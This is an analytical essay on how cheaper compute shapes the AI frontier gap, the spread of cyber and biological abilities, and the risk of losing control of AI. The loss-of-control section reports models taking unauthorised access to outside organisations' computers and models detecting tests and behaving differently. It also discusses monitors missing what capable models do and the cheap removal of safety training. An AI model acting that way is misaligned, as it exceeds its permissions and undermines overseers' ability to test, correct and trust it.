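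Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer adds almost nothing to the chance of beating a human. But chess programs can still get better at beating each other, and more compute gives a program an advantage there.

If the leader's budget stopped growing, the gap would stop widening even on the logarithmic scale. Fogelson and colleagues therefore consider AI revenue an especially important measure, since developers can keep raising their budgets only if better models earn enough to pay for the increases.

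### Which measure matters?

For coding, which kind of measure matters depends on how people use the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe one engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Another wants to give the agent the longest job it can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. The share of checks the agent passes can't go above 100%, but the length of the job it can finish has no obvious limit.

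Small differences in a model's reliability at each step make large differences in the length of task it can complete. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, the longest task it can complete with probability *q* has about −ln(q)/ε steps. A model with a 1% chance of failure per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and reducing the failure rate to 0.1% raises that to about 693.

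Fogelson and colleagues applied this to METR's time horizons, starting a leader and a meek developer at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. They assumed that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months and that the meek developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

| | 2028 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's time horizon | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
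| Meek developer's time horizon | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 96% | 99.97% |
| Meek developer's success on one-hour tasks | 69% | 97% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 26 percentage points to under 3, while the gap in time horizon grows from 35 hours to several years of full-time work. Small developers would probably catch up on routine coding, but not on projects that an agent must complete alone.

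Persuasion probably has a limit when there is no opponent, because some people won't change their minds whatever a model writes. But when two campaigns compete for the same voters, the result depends on which is more persuasive, so even a very persuasive campaign can lose to a better one. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their framework because the outcome depends on both competitors' abilities.

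Many tasks in biology, such as guiding a researcher through a known laboratory procedure, seem to have a fixed standard of success. Once a model meets that standard reliably, a better one adds little, so the ability will spread to small developers as costs fall, even if it is dangerous when misused. Searching for new drugs is more open-ended, because a model that can test more ideas or combine more evidence may keep finding better candidates. No one has measured how performance on any of these tasks in persuasion or biology grows with compute over a long enough range to confirm which ones have a fixed standard.

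### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measurements of the gap use open-weight models, because anyone can test them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that "the gap" can mean two things, even for one ability. The backward gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Only the backward gap is known at the time, and the forward gap is longer if the leader is accelerating away. In the example with a meek developer, the backward gap after three years is 1.3 years and the forward gap is 2.2 years.

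Epoch AI measured the backward gap on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was four months behind the frontier on average. This estimate counts a model as having caught up if its score is lower by an amount that could be due to chance. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), which puts it between five and eight months behind.

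Other tests give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which had questions developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers of open models probably train harder for the public tests, so those tests likely understate the lag. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their lead.

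Some of the most detailed comparisons of open and closed models are in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. Earlier open models had been 6–10 months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

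| Source | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The latest estimates disagree more. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65. A model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower if the frontier has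 just jumped. A reasonable central estimate of the lag is six months on demanding tasks and less on popular benchmarks.

The choice of measure affects these comparisons just as it affects the theory. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, more than half as far as the best American models, which averaged 28.5. On a different test, with 41 software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target about 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did.

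### What the lag says about the two theories

The convergence argument concerns developers with fixed budgets. In its example, their backward lag grows by about five months every year, even while the gap in loss shrinks. The lag of open-weight models, however, has hardly grown. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and found a lag of four months in early 2026.

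The companies behind the best open models are therefore not meek in this sense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that their lag has been stable because their compute has grown at nearly the same rate as the leaders'. We can infer little from the stable lag about how a university group or a start-up that can't raise its budget will fare.

The lag also grows and shrinks in cycles, according to SemiAnalysis. A frontier developer finds a new approach, such as training models to reason or to work as agents, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and catch up. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a few months after OpenAI's o1. A trend that starts or ends at such a moment can make the lag appear to be growing or shrinking overall when it is doing neither.

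### How much followers rely on leaders

Companies that develop open models have far less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If budgets differ tenfold and costs fall 4.5-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a delay of 18 months, about three times the central estimate of the lag.

Epoch AI considers three ways followers might catch up. The first is to discover better methods than the leaders, but that seems unlikely, because leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

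Followers can also copy leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their work. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their need for research compute.

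Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, while distilling R1 into a smaller model takes only about 4 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a quarter.

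| Follower's budget | Delay without distillation | Delay with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18 months | 7 months |
| Tripling every year | 11 months | 4 months |

The observed lags fit the right-hand column better, so distillation could account for more than half of the reduction in delay. This calculation is far from proof, because the tenfold figure covers all of a company's compute, not just its training runs, and estimates of how fast costs fall already include some distillation. Copied methods could also have produced part of the saving.

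Distillation helps the smallest developers less. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, but a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. The two models scored 94.3% and 83.9% on an easier mathematics test, so that test alone would make the small model seem to have nearly caught up.

Leading developers are also trying to prevent distillation. They can hide their models' reasoning, block suspicious accounts or keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with such restrictions. The United States has also tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth is due to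 defences against distillation and how much to limits on chips.

### Waiting for someone else to release a model

Most small developers don't need to train a frontier model. In the earlier example, an individual with $100,000 had to wait seven years to train a model with Capability X. If the medium-sized developer releases its weights in year three, the individual can download them that day and needs only enough compute to run the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. That is much faster than falling training costs alone would allow.

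Small developers that build on open models also depend on the decisions of the few large companies that release them. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was planning to keep its next models closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek's R1. A company can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. But if the main open developers stopped releasing new ones, everyone who relies on them would fall a month further behind every month, until they could afford to train something better themselves.

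## Do falling costs put dangerous abilities in more hands?

Falling costs give more people dangerous abilities, but attackers in 2026 mostly got theirs by downloading a model or using illicit access to one, which is far quicker than waiting until they can afford to train one. The resulting harm depends on skills, materials and defences as well as price. The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026 mostly exploited weaknesses that ordinary security practice can remove. Defenders may have fewer easy remedies against biological threats, though there is much less evidence about these.

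The argument that cheaper AI spreads danger goes like this:

1. A developer with a large budget is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected networks.
2. The cost of reaching that ability falls.
3. More people and organisations can then obtain it.
4. Some of them use it to cause harm.

Tucker and colleagues made a version of this argument about data in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues later made it about compute. Both groups also argue that falling costs help defenders, so wider access doesn't necessarily lead to more harm.

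### Do large developers get there first?

Falling costs seem to put dangerous cybersecurity abilities in more hands. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without planting a route for an attacker to find, and tested whether models could take administrative control of its research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The successful models ran experiments on the network's services and built or repaired their own tools. Open-weight models had already been well behind on the test of software flaws described earlier, in which Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target.

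Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Small groups may be able to develop some dangerous AI abilities. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the example of specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with those of its host. Such a model could help someone design a biological weapon, yet might take little compute to train, so a university group could build one before any frontier developer did. The example appears only in a footnote, without compute figures, so it raises a possible risk but doesn't establish it.

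A large developer's model can also have a dangerous ability that the developer doesn't know about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability can more easily go unnoticed before release.

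### How long the cost takes to fall

The earlier formula for the delay between two developers also shows how long a small group must wait to afford a dangerous ability. If the first training run costs C dollars and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of k each year, a group with a budget of B dollars waits t years:

**t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)**

The table applies this to an ability that costs $1 billion at first.

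| Budget | Cost falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

The evidence on training efficiency supports a factor of 3 to 10 for followers who can learn from strong models, so a group with $1 million would wait roughly three to six years. The last column uses the highest published estimate, which depends heavily on a few unusual models.

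The formula uses the same rate of cost decline for runs of every size. If better methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, the cost falls more slowly as it approaches a small group's budget. Suppose a run costs $1 billion at first, and the cost falls tenfold a year until it reaches $100 million, fivefold a year until it reaches $10 million, and threefold a year after that. Reaching $1 million then takes about 4.5 years, instead of three years at a constant tenfold rate.

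The formula is also limited to the compute for a successful run. A small group would also need training data, money for failed attempts and engineers who know how to train large models. Few people have that skill, and their pay has not fallen with the price of compute.

### Downloads, theft and stolen accounts

Anyone who can get a finished model doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall. The best open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier on demanding tasks, so downloading one is much faster than waiting the three to six years in the table. Someone who stole a developer's weights could have the ability even sooner, perhaps before the developer released the model.

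The remaining cost, running the model, can be small. The median run against Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released about two months later, and the time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. OpenAI can refuse to serve a customer who attempts this, but no company can refuse someone who runs downloaded weights.

Removing a model's safety training is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who removed it from GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service for customising models, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent it. Gomes also points out that being able to run a model cheaply doesn't mean being able to train one, so people who download weights still depend on someone else for the next model.

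Even some states adapt open models instead of building their own from scratch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining such models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

Criminals can also get commercial models without paying the commercial price. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes what the security company Bitsight found when it followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for a GLM model that cost $1.12 from the official service. Another seller offered a hacking program that runs on stolen API keys (codes that let software use a paid account), so the key's owner pays for the attack. A cut in official token prices makes almost no difference to buyers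 of such tools.

Bitsight also found that mentions of open-weight models rose sharply. Forum posts are a weak measure of crime, though. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same months, probably in part because of police action and a move to private channels.

### Harms that never needed a large model

For some kinds of misuse, cost stopped being a barrier some time ago. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open language models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of online attack, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with faked images.

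To keep the scale realistic, Puri started from past campaigns, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit. Puri listed the texts, images or recordings that each campaign would have to generate, then measured the computing each item took on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough even for the high estimates.

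These simulations show that the material is cheap to produce, but not that it would fool anyone. Puri used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. Puri cites some evidence from other experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Bray and colleagues found that people recognised faces generated by a small image model only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

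If these estimates are right, further price falls will add few new attackers of this kind, because nearly everyone who wants the tools can already afford them. Existing attackers could produce more material, but that doesn't always do more damage. The Brexit campaign, for example, consisted of only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. But for mass surveillance or drone swarms, more computing directly increases the harm.

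### Skills, materials and intentions

Skill was still a barrier to hacking in 2025. The research organisation RAND gave novices and more technical users a set of hacking exercises (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder exercises.

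The same team then gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck. However, nobody was trying to detect or stop the attacks, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with novices.

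Price had little to do with this change. The 2025 participants already had the chatbots and still failed, because a chatbot only gives advice that the user has to carry out, whereas the agent did the work itself. A skill barrier can therefore disappear within months when a new kind of system arrives, even if token prices stay the same.

Expertise still helps in real attacks. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that some attackers who rely on AI end up with tools that do little and that they can't improve. Sophisticated attackers, by contrast, use AI to build highly effective platforms for breaking into systems. Cheaper AI may therefore help skilled groups more than beginners, at least for now.

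Biological attacks also require materials. As Puri notes, someone whose model could describe a virus's structure would still need a laboratory to make the virus. Cheaper compute doesn't supply the equipment or the practice needed to use it.

A simple calculation shows how access, intention and these other barriers combine. Suppose that one in 10,000 people with access to an ability would use it to cause serious harm, and that each person decides independently.

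| Number with access | Chance that at least one misuses it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% |

If only one in a hundred of those willing to misuse the ability also has the necessary skills and materials, the chance with 100,000 people drops back to 10%. The share of people who are willing probably changes too. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run has a lot to lose and attracts close attention, while someone who downloads a model can stay anonymous.

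### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are the best real-world test of the argument so far. Many involved ARTEX, a free program that security professionals can use to test their own networks. It splits an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents and connects to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using a program called ARTEX since at least August, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. ARTEX let people with limited expertise automate several stages of an attack, and some attackers gained privileged access within three hours of starting on a target. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about 67,000 people. The original program disappeared from the code-sharing site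 GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining their programs with cheap, efficient open models or with access to other models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action.

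These reports support the claims that more people can obtain the ability and that some will misuse it. They don't show how much falling prices contributed, because free agent programs appeared the same year, the models improved, and some attackers paid nothing for their computing. Amazon's decoy systems recorded what were probably ARTEX agents looking for keys to commercial models, and the attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. There seem to be no public figures for the share of attacks that ran on open models.

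A Lawfare article describes an attacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to Claude, which found exposed services, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer frontier models when the article appeared. Open models could probably have done much of this work. The article argues that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, could have automated the attack just as easily.

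Some of the suspected attackers did have resources. US officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to break into government systems, including an unclassified CIA system, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the accusation. If it is true, the hackers probably already had the skills and gained mainly speed from ARTEX.

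The NCSC said that attackers were finding default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs, rather than using new flaws or known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, agents could find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI's most significant effect on cyberattacks by 2027 would come from finding and exploiting flaws in code, but the autumn attacks were less sophisticated than that.

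The agency accordingly recommended ordinary security measures, which are listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. It advised organisations to find out which of their systems are visible from the internet, close or restrict any that don't need to be, fix misconfigurations and use strong authentication. It also advised them to limit how many requests an account can make, keep thorough logs and plant decoys that waste an agent's time.

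Cheap agents make old weaknesses more dangerous because they make more targets worth attacking. An attack is worth making when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a small firm's data are worth $5,000 to a criminal and an attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected gain is $50, so an attempt that costs $100 isn't worth making, but one that costs $1 is. If better security cuts the chance of success to 0.01%, the expected gain drops to 50 cents and even the $1 attempt isn't worth making. An attacker with stolen keys pays even less, which makes even well-protected targets worth trying.

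### Cheaper tools for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. An NCSC project called DROMOS used frontier AI to look for flaws in government code and found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The NCSC's Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would have taken weeks or months to find without AI. In October, AI helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, and governments and companies worked urgently on updates.

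The best defensive tools may also be stronger than most attackers' tools. When a dangerous ability reaches small groups, the leading developers usually have better models. Pilz and colleagues suggest using those models to find vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them. This only helps organisations that get access to the better models and act on what they find.

According to Tucker and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in a given field, how widely people adopt defences, and whose abilities improve faster as costs fall. In cybersecurity, adoption looks like the weakest point. An attacker can run an agent on someone else's network without caring what it breaks, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own systems could interrupt treatment. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents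 for cyber defense* and warns that automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks. The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk actions, such as having an agent advise a person instead of changing the system.

The benefits will also be uneven. The NCSC warns that organisations that defend themselves with AI are pulling further ahead of those with poor security, according to techUK's summary of its annual review. Average security could therefore improve while small firms with no security staff become easier targets.

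Most tests of offensive ability leave out defenders, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that Haigh thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

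### Why biology may be different

Once someone has written a software fix, they can send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine takes longer because people have to develop, test and manufacture it, then give it to a population. Puri suggests that using AI to design and deploy a biological weapon could be much easier than using it to produce and distribute a vaccine, even if public institutions had far more compute. Heim and Pilz agree that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Neither work tests these judgements.

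In biology, physical constraints slow attackers as well as defenders. Someone can attack a network from a laptop, but making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practice, some of which governments can restrict. Biology therefore probably has fewer capable attackers than cybersecurity, though defences take longer to deploy after a successful attack.

Cyberattacks and pathogens also differ in how much harm a single success could do. In cybersecurity, many small attacks can add up to a serious problem, and better average security reduces the total. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could cause a catastrophe after one successful attempt, so halving the number of attempts would still leave a grave risk. For pathogens, the price of AI matters less than whether AI removes one of the remaining barriers for even a few people.

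### The time left to prepare

Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when a large developer discovers a dangerous ability and when others gain it. In that time, the developer can warn the government, measure the danger and help build defences. The period is shorter when training costs fall quickly, but the release of a comparable open model can end it much sooner.

UK AISI found that open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if that lag held, an open model would match its cyber abilities between about January and April 2027. It could take longer, because UK AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will reproduce the most recent jumps. The best closed models would also have improved by then. UK AISI found that the length of cyber operation they can reliably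 complete doubles about every five months, so a model with a six-month lead could complete operations about 2.3 times as long.

Whether a few months is enough depends on what needs fixing. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours, and many could do so. Energy companies face a harder problem because some of their old equipment was never meant to connect to the internet and is difficult to patch. Haigh advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively.

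## Does cheaper compute make losing control of AI more likely?

Cheaper compute probably makes loss of control more likely if it speeds up capability research more than safety research. If safety research gains as much, the risk could fall slightly. No developer seems to publish the figures needed to tell which is happening, and the numerical estimates come from models whose main inputs are guesses.

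Loss of control means that people permanently lose the ability to correct an AI system or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm. The usual explanation is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 in which models from leading companies gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computers, sometimes during tests. These incidents are evidence of unintended behaviour, but the companies could still stop the models.

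### Less time, more developers, more copies

The simplest argument that cheaper compute is dangerous is that it gives safety researchers less time. Suppose a dangerous level of ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that higher spending and better methods each triple effective compute every year. Developers reach that level in 3.14 years if chip prices stay flat, and in 2.66 years, almost six months sooner, if FLOP per dollar also rises 49% a year.

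Developers may not use the time they have. In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Competition is a more likely cause than the price of compute, but cheap compute increases competitive pressure by helping rivals catch up.

Cheap compute also increases the number of developers who must be careful. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 3%. With 30 developers, it would be about 26%. This calculation exaggerates the danger from latecomers because they can copy the leaders' precautions, though nothing forces them to.

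The third argument is that lower prices let people run more copies of a model. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems working together at machine speed. If the price of using a given model falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a budget that runs 10,000 copies today will run 50,000 to 100,000 next year. The copies share flaws, so if one has a bad goal, they probably all do. People can't read everything that so many copies write. Other models can read it, and they get cheaper too, but a cheap monitor may miss what a more capable model is doing.

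### What cheap compute does for safety research

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs. These would cost $13 million at $429 each, the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's attempts on the simulated network described earlier, or $5 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. Rare failures matter. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs in July 2026 before reporting that Claude had broken into three organisations. However, extra runs help less when a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

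Lower prices also let outsiders take part in safety research. At the rental price used earlier, a small training run of 10^20 FLOP costs about $200, so a university group can train hundreds of models to study how a harmful behavior arises. Outsiders can also examine open-weight models in detail, but these are less capable than the best models, and a method that works on them may fail on a stronger model.

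Plentiful compute might also make progress less surprising. If developers are already using all the chips they can get, they have no large stock of idle chips to run a new method on, and people can study each slightly better model before the next arrives. But Forethought argues that a method that works better at larger scales would produce a larger jump if it were discovered later, with more compute. In its example, a method that would save a factor of 3 in compute today might save a factor of 100 in the future.

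### How much compute goes to safety?

All of these benefits depend on developers spending some of the extra compute on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects the main public commitments and proposals. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's own calculations assume that 5% of compute goes to safety, but this figure is not measured.

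OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute, so the pledge shrank as a share of the company's total. That total grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, so a fifth of the starting amount had become about 1% of the total. The share would be higher if OpenAI counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, and lower if it spread the compute over the full four years.

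Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. It lists no separate category for safety, and safety work is hard to separate anyway because some of the research also makes models more capable. Staff numbers give a little more evidence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams after the incidents of summer 2026. Much of that work protects systems from failure or theft, which is only part of keeping a model under control.

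In Gan's model, shifting compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Customers lose services worth about two months of what they would otherwise have received.

### Danger per step and danger per month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same model to study competing developers. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is:

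**hazard per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)**

Here h is the monthly danger from using a model of the current ability, which Gan calls state hazard. The term k is the danger per unit of ability gained, or step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both grow with ability. Speed is the ability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S and cuts every later hazard to 36% of what it would have been.

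Going slower leaves the number of steps unchanged but gives researchers more time to learn before each one. It also exposes people to each model for longer, so it would raise the risk if researchers learned nothing about safety.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and that it carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, half from each kind of hazard. The 18-month and 75% figures come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of advanced AI. In the model, developers choose how much compute to put into capability research, knowing that finishing early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize.

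| Developers | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The rows for different numbers of developers support the worry that cheap compute raises the risk by attracting more developers, provided the newcomers can compete at the frontier. One careful company reduces the risk less than a rule that applies to every company. If one of the three slows to 0.06%, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

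Gan assumes the 75%, so the table doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. With 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, but Gan's model no longer produces the assumed race when the input is below about 12%.

Gan takes compute growth as given. Putting other growth rates into the same formulas, while keeping capability research at 50% of compute, gives a rough estimate of the effect of cheaper compute. In Gan's version, safety learning depends on its share of compute but not on the total. In the last column, the part of safety learning that uses compute instead grows with the total, as capability research does.

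| Compute doubles every | Takeoff period | Risk in Gan's version | Risk if safety research also gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | 79% | 74% |
| 6 months | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 22 months | 71% | 76% |
| never | 32 months | 63% | 79% |

Faster growth in compute raises the risk in one version and slightly lowers it in the other. The disagreement over cheap compute is therefore largely about whether safety researchers can learn more by using more compute. They can in large-scale testing, but it's less clear whether more compute helps them decide what goals a model should have or prove that it has them.

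### Would a pause leave a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that could support much more capable AI than anyone has yet trained. It can build up if a pause stops large training runs while factories keep making chips, or if compute grows while something delays better methods. When the pause or delay ends, developers can use the whole stock at once, and AI capabilities may jump. Opponents of a pause argue that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress.

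Gan's formulas also show how much of the delay from a pause the overhang could undo if all developers stopped capability research at the start of takeoff and later resumed at full speed.

| Compute growth during the pause | Takeoff after a 12-month pause | Takeoff after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| continues, doubling every 6 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| slows, doubling every 12 months | 14 months | 11 months |
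| stops | 18 months | 18 months |

If compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause, the pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. It still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 52%, because safety research continues. If compute stops growing as well, the chance is 40%, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project to set the model's rate of safety learning. The overhang from continued compute growth therefore removes about a third of the pause's benefit.

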